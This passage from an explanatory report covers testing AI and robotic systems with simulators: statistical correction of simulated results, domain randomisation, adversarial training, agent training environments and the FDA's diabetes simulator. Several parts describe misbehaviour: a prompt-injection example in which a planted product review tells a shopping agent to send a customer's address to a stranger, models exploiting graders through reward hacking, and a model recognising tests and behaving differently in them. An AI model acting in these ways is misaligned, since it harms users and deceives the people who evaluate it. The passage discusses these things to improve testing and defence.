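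OpenAI also has a stake in the results. It chooses the conversations, writes the grader's instructions, uses its own models as graders and decides what to publish. Other developers could try the method on their own traffic, but only people with access to OpenAI's logs can repeat the comparison with ChatGPT's real rates. Publicly registering the GPT-5.4 forecasts gave outsiders some protection, because it fixed the categories, the scoring rule and the two baselines before anyone on the team had seen the outcome. The researchers also published the results for all three versions of their analysis, including the first pre-release forecasts, which did not beat either baseline by a statistically significant margin.

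## Combining many simulated trials with a few real ones

OpenAI could check its replay forecasts only after a model's release. A company that can run some real trials beforehand can measure its simulator's error and subtract it. The main method for this is prediction-powered inference, in which the tester runs many simulated trials, repeats a random few of them in reality, and uses the differences to correct the simulated average.

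Statisticians devised the method for scientists who have many machine predictions and a few careful measurements. In astronomy, for example, a program can classify far more galaxies than people have time to label. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) applied the method to robots, under the name SureSim, in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*.

### The corrected estimate

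The tester draws $n$ scenarios at random from the deployment distribution and runs each one both in reality and in simulation. Let $Y_i$ be 1 if the system passes scenario $i$ in reality and 0 if it fails, and let $Z_i$ be the same for the simulated run. The tester then draws $N$ more scenarios and runs them only in simulation, with results $Z'_j$. The estimate of the real pass rate is

$$\hat\mu=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}Z'_j+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-Z_i).$$

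The first term is the pass rate in the extra simulated trials. The second, called the rectifier, is the average difference between real and simulated results in the paired trials.

If the system's true pass rate is $\mu_Y$ in reality and $\mu_Z$ in simulation, the first term averages $\mu_Z$ and the rectifier averages $\mu_Y-\mu_Z$, so their sum averages $\mu_Y$. The estimate is therefore unbiased even when the simulator is poor, as long as the paired and the extra scenarios come from the same distribution.

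This guarantee holds even for a useless simulator, so it does not mean that the simulator improves the estimate. If a simulator reports a pass on every run, the first term is 1, the rectifier is the real pass rate minus 1, and the estimate is the pass rate in the real trials. If it decides each run by a coin toss, the estimate is still right on average, but the tosses add noise, and the tester would do better to ignore the simulator.

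### A worked example

Suppose a company tests a robot that packs groceries. It runs 50 scenes in both settings:

| | Passed in reality | Failed in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Passed in simulation | 28 | 8 |
| Failed in simulation | 2 | 12 |

The robot passed 30 of the 50 real trials (60%) and 36 of the 50 simulated ones (72%), so the rectifier is −0.12. It passed 70% of another 1,000 simulated trials. The corrected estimate is $0.70-0.12=0.58$.

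The uncertainty comes from both terms. The difference $Y_i-Z_i$ was 1 in two trials, −1 in eight and 0 in the rest, so its variance is $10/50-0.12^2=0.1856$. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1856}{50}+\frac{0.70\times0.30}{1000}}\approx0.063.$$

The 50 real trials alone give an estimate of 0.60 with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.6\times0.4/50}\approx0.069$. Reducing the standard error to 0.063 without simulation would take about 61 real trials, so the simulator reduces the number needed by roughly 18%. Saving 11 trials may not justify building a simulator, but it is useful to a company that already has one.

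Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 50 pairs, so a million more simulated trials would hardly reduce it. The correction also fixes only the average. Eight of the 36 simulated passes still failed in the real trial, a false clearance risk of 22%.

### When simulation helps

Let $\sigma_Y$ and $\sigma_Z$ be the standard deviations of the real and simulated results, and $\rho$ the correlation between them across paired trials. The variance of the difference is

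$$\sigma_Y^2+\sigma_Z^2-2\rho\,\sigma_Y\sigma_Z.$$

With unlimited simulation, this is the only remaining source of uncertainty. The correction gives a more precise estimate than real trials alone if the expression is smaller than $\sigma_Y^2$, which requires $\rho>\sigma_Z/(2\sigma_Y)$. If the two variances are equal, the correlation must exceed 0.5. Below that, the plain correction makes the estimate less precise.

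The tester can avoid this loss by giving the simulator a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat\mu_\lambda=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-\lambda Z_i)+\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}Z'_j.$$

A weight of 1 gives the plain correction, and a weight of 0 uses only the real trials. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight. With unlimited simulation, its variance is smallest at $\lambda=\rho\,\sigma_Y/\sigma_Z$, where it is $1-\rho^2$ times the variance from real trials alone. This is a form of control variates, an older technique that makes an average more precise by using a related quantity that is easier to measure.

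The table gives the number of paired trials that would match 100 real trials on their own, assuming equal variances and unlimited simulation:

| Correlation across trials | Plain correction | Best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 140 | 91 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 75 |
| 0.7 | 60 | 51 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 19 |

The grocery robot's simulated and real results have a correlation of about 0.58. The best weight is about 0.60, which changes the estimate to 0.59 and cuts the standard error to 0.057. This weight reduces the number of real trials needed by 32%, compared with 18% for the plain correction. However, 50 pairs give only a rough estimate of the correlation, and values from about 0.36 to 0.74 would fit these results. The company therefore can't be sure that the plain correction helps at all.

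Simulated and real results can correlate strongly across systems but weakly across individual trials. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compares the success rates of six robot policies in a world model with their real ones, using 90 matched sessions per policy, and finds a correlation of 0.983. A simulator could achieve that correlation by getting each policy's average success rate right, even if it mispredicted which sessions would fail, and it would then save few real trials.

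Chance also limits the correlation. If a robot has a 60% chance of success in every scene, luck alone determines which trials succeed, so even a perfect simulator can't predict their outcomes. A simulator is most useful when some scenes are much harder than others and the robot also fails more often in those scenes in simulation.

### SureSim's savings on a robot arm

Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim with a Franka Panda arm and about 120 objects, most of them toy kitchen items. They generated a 3D model of each object from a single photograph and copied the robot, table and cameras into a physics engine. They evaluated two policies:

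- A diffusion policy, which generates movements by gradually refining random noise, had learned from 200 demonstrations to put a tomato on a plate. The test was whether it could do the same with other objects.
- π0, a general-purpose robot model, had received extra training with seven objects. It had to put a named object into a box.

The robot earned partial credit for steps such as a successful grasp. To raise the correlation, the researchers used the same random seed in reality and simulation. They also averaged 20 simulated runs for each real starting position, shifting the object slightly each time.

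With 60 pairs, the correlation was about 0.7 for the diffusion policy. Up to 700 extra simulated trials narrowed the confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16, which saved more than 25% of the hardware trials. For π0, with four possible starting positions, the correlation was 0.59 and the extra simulated trials saved just over 20% of the hardware trials. The benefit for π0 levelled off after about 500 extra simulated trials.

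Based on the variances alone, the savings should have been larger. For the diffusion policy, the variance was 0.054 for the difference and 0.104 for the real scores, which would allow a saving of about 48% with unlimited simulation. One likely reason for the shortfall is that SureSim's intervals are guaranteed to hold for small samples, so they have to allow for extreme values. The difference between two scores can range from −1 to 1, twice the range of a single score, which lies between 0 and 1.

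When Badithela and colleagues left out π0's hardest starting position, none of the SureSim methods beat real trials alone. The policy nearly always succeeded from the other three positions, with an average real score of 0.98. The correlation fell to −0.05, and the difference had twice the variance of the real scores. The robot, policy and simulator were the same as before, so a correlation measured on one mix of scenarios may not hold for another.

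### Driving and a walking robot

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, used the weighted correction to evaluate self-driving software at the chip company NVIDIA. They also worked out how much a limited number of simulated trials can achieve. At the best weight, the variance falls by the factor

$$1-\frac{N}{N+n}\,\rho^2.$$

The simulator reconstructs recorded drives, and the same driving software produced the real and simulated results. The two measures were how close the car came to other vehicles and how far it strayed from the centre of its lane. At intersections, there were 138 pairs of real and simulated drives, plus 781 extra simulated drives. For the distance to other vehicles, the correlation between real and simulated results was 0.995 and the variance of the estimate fell by 82.9%. Reaching the same precision with real driving alone would have taken 807 samples. On curved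 roads, with 75 pairs, the variance fell by 69.5% and 74.3% for the two measures.

With a correlation of 0.995, unlimited simulation would have cut the variance by 99%. The number of simulated drives limited the reduction here, whereas SureSim soon reached the limit set by its paired real and simulated trials. Such a high correlation is easier to reach when the simulator recreates the same drive that supplied the real measurement. The correlation is also for average distances in ordinary traffic, which are much easier to predict than crashes.

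The same method barely helped with a four-legged robot. Luo and colleagues measured how closely the robot followed commands to move at a given speed, using 200 paired trials and 400 additional simulated ones. The correlation between real and simulated results was 0.07, so the method reduced the variance of the estimate by only 0.3%.

They then used 50 of the pairs to train a small model that predicts the real error from the simulated error and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62 but left only 150 pairs for the estimate, and the variance fell by about 6% overall. The paper equates this gain to 38% more real tests. That figure appears to leave out the pairs used for training, since a 6% lower variance is equivalent to only about 6% more tests.

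Badithela and colleagues also found a weakness in the confidence intervals that Luo's group uses, which rely on an estimate of variance from the pairs that may be too small by chance. On artificial data with a known average, these intervals sometimes missed the true value more often than they should, and this got worse as simulated trials were added. SureSim's intervals did not have this problem, though they were wider in some of those cases. SureSim has the advantage at the very high confidence that safety work may require, because the other intervals widen much faster as confidence rises and often become too wide to be useful.

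### Later attempts to save real trials

Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, argue that prediction-powered inference can't take full advantage of plentiful simulated data, because scarce real data limits the correction. Their method uses a set of simulators with different settings. Before each real trial, an algorithm bets on whether the result will be above or below the current estimate. It bets more when the simulators predict a large gap with little uncertainty, and the size of the bet becomes that trial's weight in the final average. Simulators that predict well have more influence on later bets.

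The method was tested on a robot arm that moves a small bucket 102 mm, by measuring how far the bucket landed from its target. With 30 real trials at a time, most of the simulator banks gave a better estimate than the plain average, but a deliberately skewed bank did not. The evidence is thin, because the 90 sets of 30 overlapped and came from the same 119 trials that supplied the reference value. Unequal weights can also bias the estimate, and the practical version of the method isn't guaranteed to prevent this.

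A simulator's errors may cancel out when it is used to compare two policies. If it is equally wrong about both in each scenario, testing them from the same starting point should need few real trials. Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, tested this with 45 policies on each of two simulated walking and running tasks. A physics engine stood in for reality, and a neural network trained on its data was the simulator.

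The network ranked the policies well, with a Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.96 on one task and 0.80 on the other. But its errors on two policies that started from the same state were almost uncorrelated, with average correlations of 0.01 and 0.09, because the policies soon moved differently. Matching the starting states changed the spread of the estimates by less than 3%.

Ariq and Ahmad aimed to halve the number of real trials but missed that target on both tasks. On the walking task, their method chose better policies than real trials alone when the budget was 16 or 32 trials, but worse ones when it was 64.

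### Real trials that don't represent real use

The proof that the correction is unbiased assumes that trials are drawn at random from the deployment distribution. Suppose the grocery robot's simulator overstates its success by 5 points in daylight and 30 points in the dark, and 40% of the real work happens in the dark. Engineers should then subtract 15 points from the simulated success rate. If they run all their real trials in daylight, they will subtract only 5, and the estimate will be 10 points too high. Running more simulated trials will narrow the confidence interval but won't remove this error.

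Luo and colleagues acknowledge that companies often collect data on interesting or dangerous situations instead of typical ones. Other testers choose their trials deliberately to save effort. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), for example, uses 100 real trials with selected camera angles, table heights and object positions. Results from trials chosen this way can't go straight into the formula above. If the tester knows how likely each scenario was to be chosen, importance-sampling weights can correct for the selection.

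SureSim itself didn't fully meet the assumption. Its extra simulated trials used objects from public 3D libraries, because nobody has thousands of real objects with matching models. In the test of π0 with four starting positions, the average simulated score was 0.82 for the paired objects and 0.77 for the library ones. The corrected estimate therefore comes to about 0.78, although the average real score was 0.83. The correction can't show whether this gap is due to chance or to the library objects being harder to pick up.

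Some scenarios can't be run twice. For example, a customer who has already argued with a shop's agent can't have the same argument afresh. Luo and colleagues suggest looser pairings, such as matching a real drive with a similar simulated one or with the average result for its category (city driving at night, for example). Looser pairings lower the correlation between real and simulated results but needn't cause bias. Leaving out every scenario that is hard to reproduce causes bias if the simulator's errors differ in those scenarios.

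### When a calibration expires

A correction applies only to one version of the system, the simulator and the scorer, and to one mix of situations. Suppose a software update raises the grocery robot's simulated pass rate from 70% to 80%. Using the old correction of −12 points, the company would expect a real pass rate of 68%. But the robot may have improved only by learning a behavior that works just in the simulator, as the navigation policies did when they learned to slide along walls, and its real pass rate may still be 58%.

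Only new real trials can show whether the update changed the correction, and a small number won't show it reliably. With 50 pairs before the update and 50 after, the standard error of the change in the correction is about 8.6 points, so a shift of less than about 17 points could be due to chance. A developer that updates its software every few weeks would have to keep collecting pairs.

*Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026) takes this approach to training AI agents that do research. A world model predicts the scores for most of the agents' runs, but a small share are also executed for real, and the researchers use the pairs of predicted and real scores to keep correcting the predictions. Luo and colleagues point out that results from an earlier version of a system can be used in place of simulated results. These older results can make the estimate more precise, but the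 real results in the pairs still have to come from the new version.

If engineers adjust the simulator's friction or lighting until it matches 50 real trials, the simulated and real results will differ less in those trials than in new ones. The engineers therefore need new pairs of simulated and real trials to estimate the correction.

### Failures too rare for the pairs

Suppose a system passes all 50 paired trials in both settings, and fails once in 10,000 simulated trials. Every paired difference is zero, so the rectifier and its estimated variance are both zero. The formula then gives a failure rate of one in 10,000 with a small standard error. But by the $3/n$ rule, after 50 pairs without a disagreement, the simulator could still miss real failures in up to 6% of scenarios, which would make the true failure rate up to about 600 times the estimate.

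The tester would need about 30,000 pairs of simulated and real trials, with no missed failures, to show that the simulator misses real failures in fewer than one scenario in 10,000. The same number of real trials without any failure would show directly that the system itself fails less often than that, so simulation would not reduce the number of real trials needed. Luo and colleagues therefore limit their method to average performance and leave rare failures to separate tests.

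## Training in simulated environments and its effect on later tests

When a simulated test exposes a weakness, developers often train the system in the same simulator until the weakness disappears. This can make the system more robust outside the simulator too. But a high score in that simulator is then weaker evidence of robustness, because it may reflect practice with the simulator rather than skill at the task.

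### Varying the simulator's settings

A robot trained in one simulated room may come to rely on details that no real room shares, such as the exact shade of the table. Domain randomisation prevents this by changing such details throughout training. The robot has to learn whatever works across all the variations, and the developer hopes that reality will look like one more of them. If $\xi$ stands for the simulator's settings and $p(\xi)$ for the distribution that supplies them, training minimises the average error

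$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p(\xi)}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p(x\mid\xi)}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big].$$

Here $x$ is an image produced under those settings, $f(x)$ is the system's answer, $y$ is the right answer and $\ell$ is the penalty for the difference. The range of settings has to include conditions like the real ones, but individual settings don't have to be realistic.

*Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (Tobin, Fong and colleagues, 2017) describes a network trained in simulation to locate simple shapes on a table. The researchers gave every simulated surface random colours or patterns, moved the camera and lights, and added up to ten irrelevant objects. On 480 real webcam images, the network's average error was about 1.5 cm, low enough for a robot to pick objects out of clutter. Its error on simulated images was only 0.3 to 0.5 cm, so tests in simulation still overstated its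 accuracy by a factor of three to five. Two years later, OpenAI trained a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube using a version of this method that automatically widened the range of random variation as the hand improved.

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, measured which variations matter, using more than 10,000 real trials. They trained a two-armed robot entirely in simulation on five tasks, such as stacking bowls and placing a cup. They then tested it in simulated conditions that it had not met in training, and in reality. These are the average success rates over the five tasks:

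| Varied in training | New simulated conditions | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.4% | 7.2% |
| Irrelevant objects | 21.8% | 8.4% |
| Lighting | 26.0% | 12.9% |
| Background | 27.4% | 15.4% |
| Camera position | 32.6% | 20.8% |
| Table height | 38.6% | 26.6% |
| All five | 52.8% | 37.8% |

The simulated tests ranked the training methods correctly but overstated every success rate. Varying the table height and camera position helped most, perhaps because the robot learned to adapt its movements to what the camera showed. How often the settings changed also mattered. When the simulator replaced the background at every step instead of once per run, the real-world success rate for placing the cup rose from 10.2% to 23.1%.

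Training with a wider range of object positions isn't always better. *AffordSim* (2026) reports real trials in which a robot had to put a banana on a plate, with the objects placed within a 10 cm area. For the best of the policies tested, success rose from 10% with no variation in position during training to 50% with a range of 20 cm, then fell to 40% with 30 cm. Each figure comes from only ten trials, so the drop amounts to one trial. But the 30 cm version had also trained on more than twice as many demonstrations as the 20 cm version, without any visible gain.

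Randomisation can also reduce performance somewhat in ordinary conditions. In a simulated screw-grasping task in *ARSTAG* (2026), a policy trained with varied backgrounds succeeded 72.5% of the time when the background stayed the same, compared with 87.5% for one trained without them. When the background changed, the policy trained with varied backgrounds succeeded 77.5% of the time, while the other never succeeded.

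A developer who tests only in the unvaried simulator will see the drawback of randomisation but not its benefit. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), a riding policy trained without randomisation stayed upright in 95% of runs in its own simulator, about as often as two policies trained with it (91% and 94%). On the real bicycle, strong vibrations made policies trained without randomisation fall at once.

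### Training against attacks

Random variation seldom produces the worst case, and an attacker looks for exactly that. Adversarial training therefore includes an attacker in the training process. For an image classifier with adjustable parameters $\theta$, the aim is

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

At each training step, a program searches for the change $\delta$ to an image, no larger than $\varepsilon$, that most misleads the classifier. The classifier then trains on the altered image. It must learn to classify every slightly altered version of each image correctly, which takes more examples than ordinary training.

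Developers who lack enough real pictures can add some made by an image generator. Each new picture needs a label. This may come from an ordinary classifier, but the system also learns any mistakes in the labels. The added pictures help most if they contain variety that the original ones lack. However many pictures are added, the training covers only the kind and size of change that the attack program was allowed to make.

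Software agents face a different attack, in which someone hides an instruction in material the agent reads. For example, a product review read by a shopping agent might include an instruction to send the customer's address to a stranger. To train against this, developers plant such instructions in mock web pages, then reward the agent for completing the customer's task and penalise it for obeying the planted text. A second language model can write the attacks and learn from the ones that work, so the attacks become harder to resist as the agent improves.

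Training an agent against attacks in a simulated environment can teach it to distrust every instruction on a page, including genuine ones such as "enter your postcode to see delivery times". Testers therefore need to measure how often the agent completes legitimate tasks as well as how often attacks succeed. They also need attacks from a source not used in training, because the agent may have learned only to recognise the style of the model that wrote the training attacks.

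Practice in ignoring harmless text may help agents too. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, trained an agent in WebShop, a mock shopping site, and tested it on simulated household chores in a text game called ALFWorld. Training in the shop cut its success rate at chores from 25.8% to 10.8%. When the researchers added irrelevant text to about half of the training runs, the rate fell only to 17.8%, and the agent still improved at shopping. But the agent trained with the added text did slightly worse on a box-pushing puzzle than the one trained without it. None of the added text was an attack, so the study doesn't establish that this practice protects against attacks.

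### Artificial changes and natural ones

The strongest evidence that robustness to artificial changes may not carry over to reality comes from image recognition. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 models trained to recognise objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Some tests used artificial changes, such as blur, noise, simulated fog and deliberate attacks, while others used unaltered photographs from new sources.

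A model that is better at ordinary photographs usually does better on the new ones too, without being any more robust. Taori and colleagues therefore defined effective robustness as

$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\text{acc}_1(f)),$$

where $\text{acc}_1$ is the model's accuracy on ordinary photographs, $\text{acc}_2$ is its accuracy on the new ones, and $\beta$ predicts the second from the first, based on models without any special robustness training. If models with 80% accuracy on the ordinary photographs typically get 68% on the new ones, a model that gets 70% has an effective robustness of 2 points.

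Researchers collected one set of new photographs, ImageNetV2, by repeating the procedure used to create the original test. Effective robustness on this set had a correlation of only 0.24 with robustness to artificial corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to attacks. Developers could therefore infer little from a model's resistance to blur and noise about how well it would handle new photographs.

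Adversarial training helped with small natural changes between neighbouring video frames. On one set of videos, it gave models an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, meaning they were that much more accurate than expected of models with their starting accuracy. But it also lowered their starting accuracy so much that, among models of one common design, those with adversarial training were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the hardest of these frames than the same model without it.

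Training on larger and more varied collections of photographs was the only approach that helped with several natural changes, but its effect was small and inconsistent. In the best case, it reduced the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points. One model trained on 300 times as many images as usual gained no robustness.

Later results were more encouraging. Hendrycks and colleagues introduced a test made up of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, and training with artificially altered images did help on it. On that test, Taori and colleagues found an effective robustness of 11.2 points for a combination of two ways of altering training images, 22.7 points for one adversarially trained model and up to 29.1 points for models trained on more data. In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web. Its accuracy under several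 natural changes was much higher than its accuracy on ordinary photographs would have predicted.

In the robot trials of Jin and colleagues, training with artificial variation also improved performance in reality. One likely reason is that they varied things that differ between a simulator and a laboratory, such as the position of the camera, whereas blur and noise are not the main differences between collections of photographs. The robots also had more room to improve, since they almost always failed when trained without any variation.

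### Training environments for language-model agents

AI companies now train language models in simulated workplaces on a large scale. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI companies and their suppliers for a newsletter published by Epoch AI, a research group. They describe a training environment as a set of actions a model can take and the files, programs or mock websites that determine what those actions do. Each task adds an instruction and a grader. In a copy of Excel, for example, the instruction might be to build a table of revenue by region, and the grader might compare the result with a reference solution. The customer-service test *τ-bench* has the same parts, so a developer could train an agent in it with little extra work.

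The reward is usually the grader's score. In GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, the model attempts the same task several times. An attempt with reward $R_i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{sd}(R)},$$

and training makes the actions in attempts with a positive advantage more likely. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure one of −0.58. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the model learns nothing, because no attempt was better than another. Several interviewees therefore wanted tasks that the model already solves at least 2–3% of the time. One said that a developer might drop a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time.

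Some AI companies build environments themselves, and others buy them from start-ups or from firms that used to supply hand-labelled data. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the AI industry, counted more than 35 companies selling environments. It reports that a copy of a website often costs about \$20,000 and that OpenAI bought hundreds of them to develop ChatGPT Agent, which operates websites for its users. According to Barber and Denain, a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost around \$300,000, and a single task usually costs \$200 to \$2,000.

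The first environments covered mathematics and coding, but demand is growing for ones that simulate office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than \$1 billion on environments over the following year. AI companies spend much more on computing power. OpenAI's research computing alone was projected to cost about \$19 billion in 2026.

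The quality of training environments has not kept up with demand. One researcher at an AI company told Barber and Denain that many website copies are too buggy to be useful. A poor task can waste more money than it cost to buy, because training on one task uses about \$2,400 of computing power, according to an estimate by the company Mechanize.

The market for simulated environments also makes independent testing harder. An environment can be used for training or testing, and suppliers often sell the same one to several AI companies because exclusive rights cost four to five times as much. An evaluator who buys an environment therefore can't assume that the model being tested has never trained in it.

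### How training weakens a test

The simplest problem is that a model may have memorised the test. Suppose it passes a share $p$ of new tasks and a share $m$ of tasks that it met in training, and that a fraction $c$ of the test consists of tasks it has met. Its score will be

$$p+c\,(m-p).$$

If a model passes 50% of new tasks and 95% of familiar ones, and 30% of the test is familiar, it will score 63.5%, which is 13.5 points above its pass rate on new tasks. Testers can reduce this error by writing new tasks, or by changing names and numbers so that a memorised answer is no longer correct.

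Testing an agent on new tasks in its training environment doesn't reveal habits that work only in that environment. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained agents in BabyAI, a simple grid world that lists the available actions at every step. One agent came to depend on the list. Its score on the WebShop site, which has no such list, was 28.6 before the training and 10.3 after. New tasks in BabyAI would not have exposed the problem, because they come with the same list. The wheeled robots that learned to slide along simulated walls had a similar habit.

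Jain and Sandhu warn that training an agent with simulated customers who volunteer information too early could reinforce its tendency to ask fewer questions, because asking fewer earns the same reward. The agent might then fail to ask a real customer for details it needs. Jain and Sandhu haven't tested this by training an agent.

Training can also teach a model to exploit the grader, because a shortcut earns the same reward as honest work. If 63 of 64 attempts at a task fail and one passes by a trick, the trick gets an advantage of $\sqrt{63}$ (about 7.9), far more than an honest success gets on a task the model often solves. A test with the same grader will count the trick as a pass, so the score will rise even if the model has learned nothing else.

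Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to such tricks as the most important quality of an environment. Barber and Denain note that models had become better at avoiding these tricks over the previous year. But METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested the same way, which suggests that the problem is far from solved.

A model trained on thousands of mock websites may learn what they look like, which would make it easier for the model to recognise a test and behave differently in it.

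### Testing outside the training environment

A developer can guard against all four problems by training in one family of environments, testing in another that different people have built in a different way, and then confirming the result in reality. The second family should differ in its programs, the form of its instructions, its simulated users and its graders. A held-out environment of this kind is a much harder test than a set of held-out tasks, as the experiments of Xi and colleagues show. An agent that trained only on easy shopping tasks improved by 60 points on hard tasks in the same shop. The gains mostly disappeared when agents moved to other environments:

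| Trained in | Change there | Average change in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop (shopping) | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA (web search) | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft (crafting game) | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld (household chores) | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI (grid world) | +21.8 | −3.2 |

These agents used a small language model and trained in one environment each, whereas the leading companies train agents in many. Xi and colleagues also trained one agent in all five environments. It did well in all of them, but that left no unfamiliar environment in which to test whether its skills would carry over.

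Testers can't judge by appearance which environments are different enough. Training on web search raised the shopping score by 18.5 points, probably because both tasks require good search queries. Liu and colleagues trained one agent on household chores and another on the abstract box-pushing puzzle, then tested both in a simulated science laboratory. Although the laboratory resembles the household much more than it resembles the puzzle, the model's success rate fell from 18% to 10% after training on chores and to 13% after training on the puzzle.

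Testing an agent in a few unfamiliar environments also leaves a lot of uncertainty about how it will perform in others, however many runs the test includes. The score of the agent trained in WebShop changed by between −2.4 and +12.2 points in the other four environments. If these four were a random sample of all the environments where it might be used, the 95% confidence interval for its average change would run from about −5 to +15 points, so the data can't establish that training in WebShop improved its average score elsewhere.

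Held-out environments also lose their value if developers keep using them to choose between versions of a model. Suppose 20 versions all have a true success rate of 50%, and the developer tests each one on 100 tasks. The best score will typically be about 59% by luck alone. The developer needs new tasks to measure the chosen version's true success rate. Those tasks need to come from a new environment if the choice may have favoured behaviour that works only in the old one.

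Real trials remain necessary because training can change the sim-to-real gap. In a second experiment, Jin and colleagues first had robots imitate demonstrations, then gave some of them further training by trial and error in simulation:

| Training | New simulated conditions | Reality | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 18.4% | 5.6% | 12.8 points |
| Imitation, then trial and error | 53.4% | 33.4% | 20.0 points |
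| The same, with domain randomisation | 70.8% | 42.8% | 28.0 points |

Each addition improved the robot's real performance but widened the gap between its success rates in simulation and in reality. The gap was widest when the robot had to hit a block with a hammer. After the fullest training, it succeeded at this task 72% of the time in simulation and 16.2% in reality. The average gap after the imitation stage was 12.8 points. A developer who subtracted that figure from the final simulated average would have expected a real success rate of 58%, about 15 points too high.

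## What regulators require before they accept simulated evidence

In January 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted a computer simulation of people with type 1 diabetes as a substitute for animal trials of software that controls insulin pumps. People with this disease make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar. The software, called a closed-loop algorithm, reads a glucose sensor under the skin every few minutes and sets the pump's dose. A large overdose can kill, so the FDA wanted evidence of safety before anyone tried such an algorithm on a patient.

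### The diabetes simulator

Researchers at the University of Virginia and the University of Padova built the simulator, which is known as UVA/Padova. At its core are equations for the movement of glucose and insulin through the body. The amount of glucose in the blood, $G_p$, changes at the rate

$$\frac{dG_p}{dt}=EGP+R_a-U_{ii}-E-k_1G_p+k_2G_t.$$

The liver releases glucose at the rate $EGP$, and a meal adds it at the rate $R_a$. The brain and some other tissues use glucose at the rate $U_{ii}$ regardless of the insulin level, and the kidneys remove any excess at the rate $E$. The last two terms describe the exchange of glucose with slower tissues such as muscle, which hold the amount $G_t$. Insulin reduces the liver's output and makes muscle take up more glucose. Other parts of the simulator reproduce the sensor's errors, the pump's limited precision and the delay before insulin under the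 skin reaches the blood.

A virtual patient is one set of values for the rates and delays in these equations. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) describes 300 virtual patients: 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. The researchers started from measurements of 204 people without diabetes who had eaten a meal containing traceable glucose, then adjusted the values to represent diabetes. They compared the virtual patients with real ones on how far a unit of insulin lowers blood sugar and how much this varies from person to person. The variation matters because an algorithm that suits the average patient may overdose an unusually sensitive one. The researchers also compared the virtual patients' glucose readings with those of children in clinical studies and of adults whose blood sugar doctors had deliberately lowered.

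The FDA accepted the simulator only for tests before human trials. For that purpose, it had to expose algorithms that were too dangerous to try under medical supervision, but it didn't have to predict how patients would fare at home over several months. The animal tests it replaced were also fairly weak, since a few healthy animals can't represent the differences between children and adults with diabetes.

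Human trials still followed. *Multinational Study of Subcutaneous Model-Predictive Closed-Loop Control* (Kovatchev, Cobelli, Renard and colleagues, 2010) tested 20 adults in hospital with an algorithm designed entirely in simulation. They had 5 overnight episodes of low blood sugar with the algorithm and 23 when they chose their own doses under a doctor's supervision. *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues, 2019) followed 168 people for six months. Patients using a closed-loop system increased their time in the target blood sugar range from 61% to 71%, while the comparison group stayed at 59%.

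The simulator that the FDA accepted had known weaknesses. It reproduced low blood sugar poorly, so its developers added the body's hormonal response in a 2013 version. They later added changes in a patient's sensitivity to insulin over the day. An algorithm that passed in the first version could still have failed in patients for reasons that the simulator left out, which is one reason the first human trials took place in hospital.

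### Setting the evidence by the risk

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers turned this kind of reasoning into a general procedure for medical devices in its standard V&V 40 (2018). The FDA recommends a similar one in *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), which is guidance and not binding law. A manufacturer works through these steps:

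1. It states the question that the simulation will help to answer.
2. It defines the context of use, meaning what exactly the simulation will contribute and what other evidence there will be.
3. It judges the model's risk from two things: how much the simulation influences the decision, and how much harm a wrong decision could do.
4. It sets goals for the evidence, such as how closely the validation tests must resemble the context of use. A higher risk calls for stricter goals.
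5. It gathers the evidence and judges whether the goals have been met. If they haven't, it can improve the simulator, collect more evidence or give the simulation a smaller role.

The US Navy's procedure, as Hall and Turner describe it, follows the same logic. Users must first specify what they need. "I need a missile flyout model" is too vague because it leaves out the conditions and the level of detail. Reviewers then rate the existing evidence on ten characteristics of the simulator and its documentation, and pay for further checks only where the remaining risk is too high. One of the three groups of characteristics is usability, because people can misuse an accurate simulator if its manual is out of date or they lack training.

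Suppose an online shop applies these steps to a customer-service agent that it has tested with simulated customers. The evidence it needs depends on the decision:

| | Choosing an agent for a supervised pilot | Letting the agent issue refunds alone |
|---|---|---|
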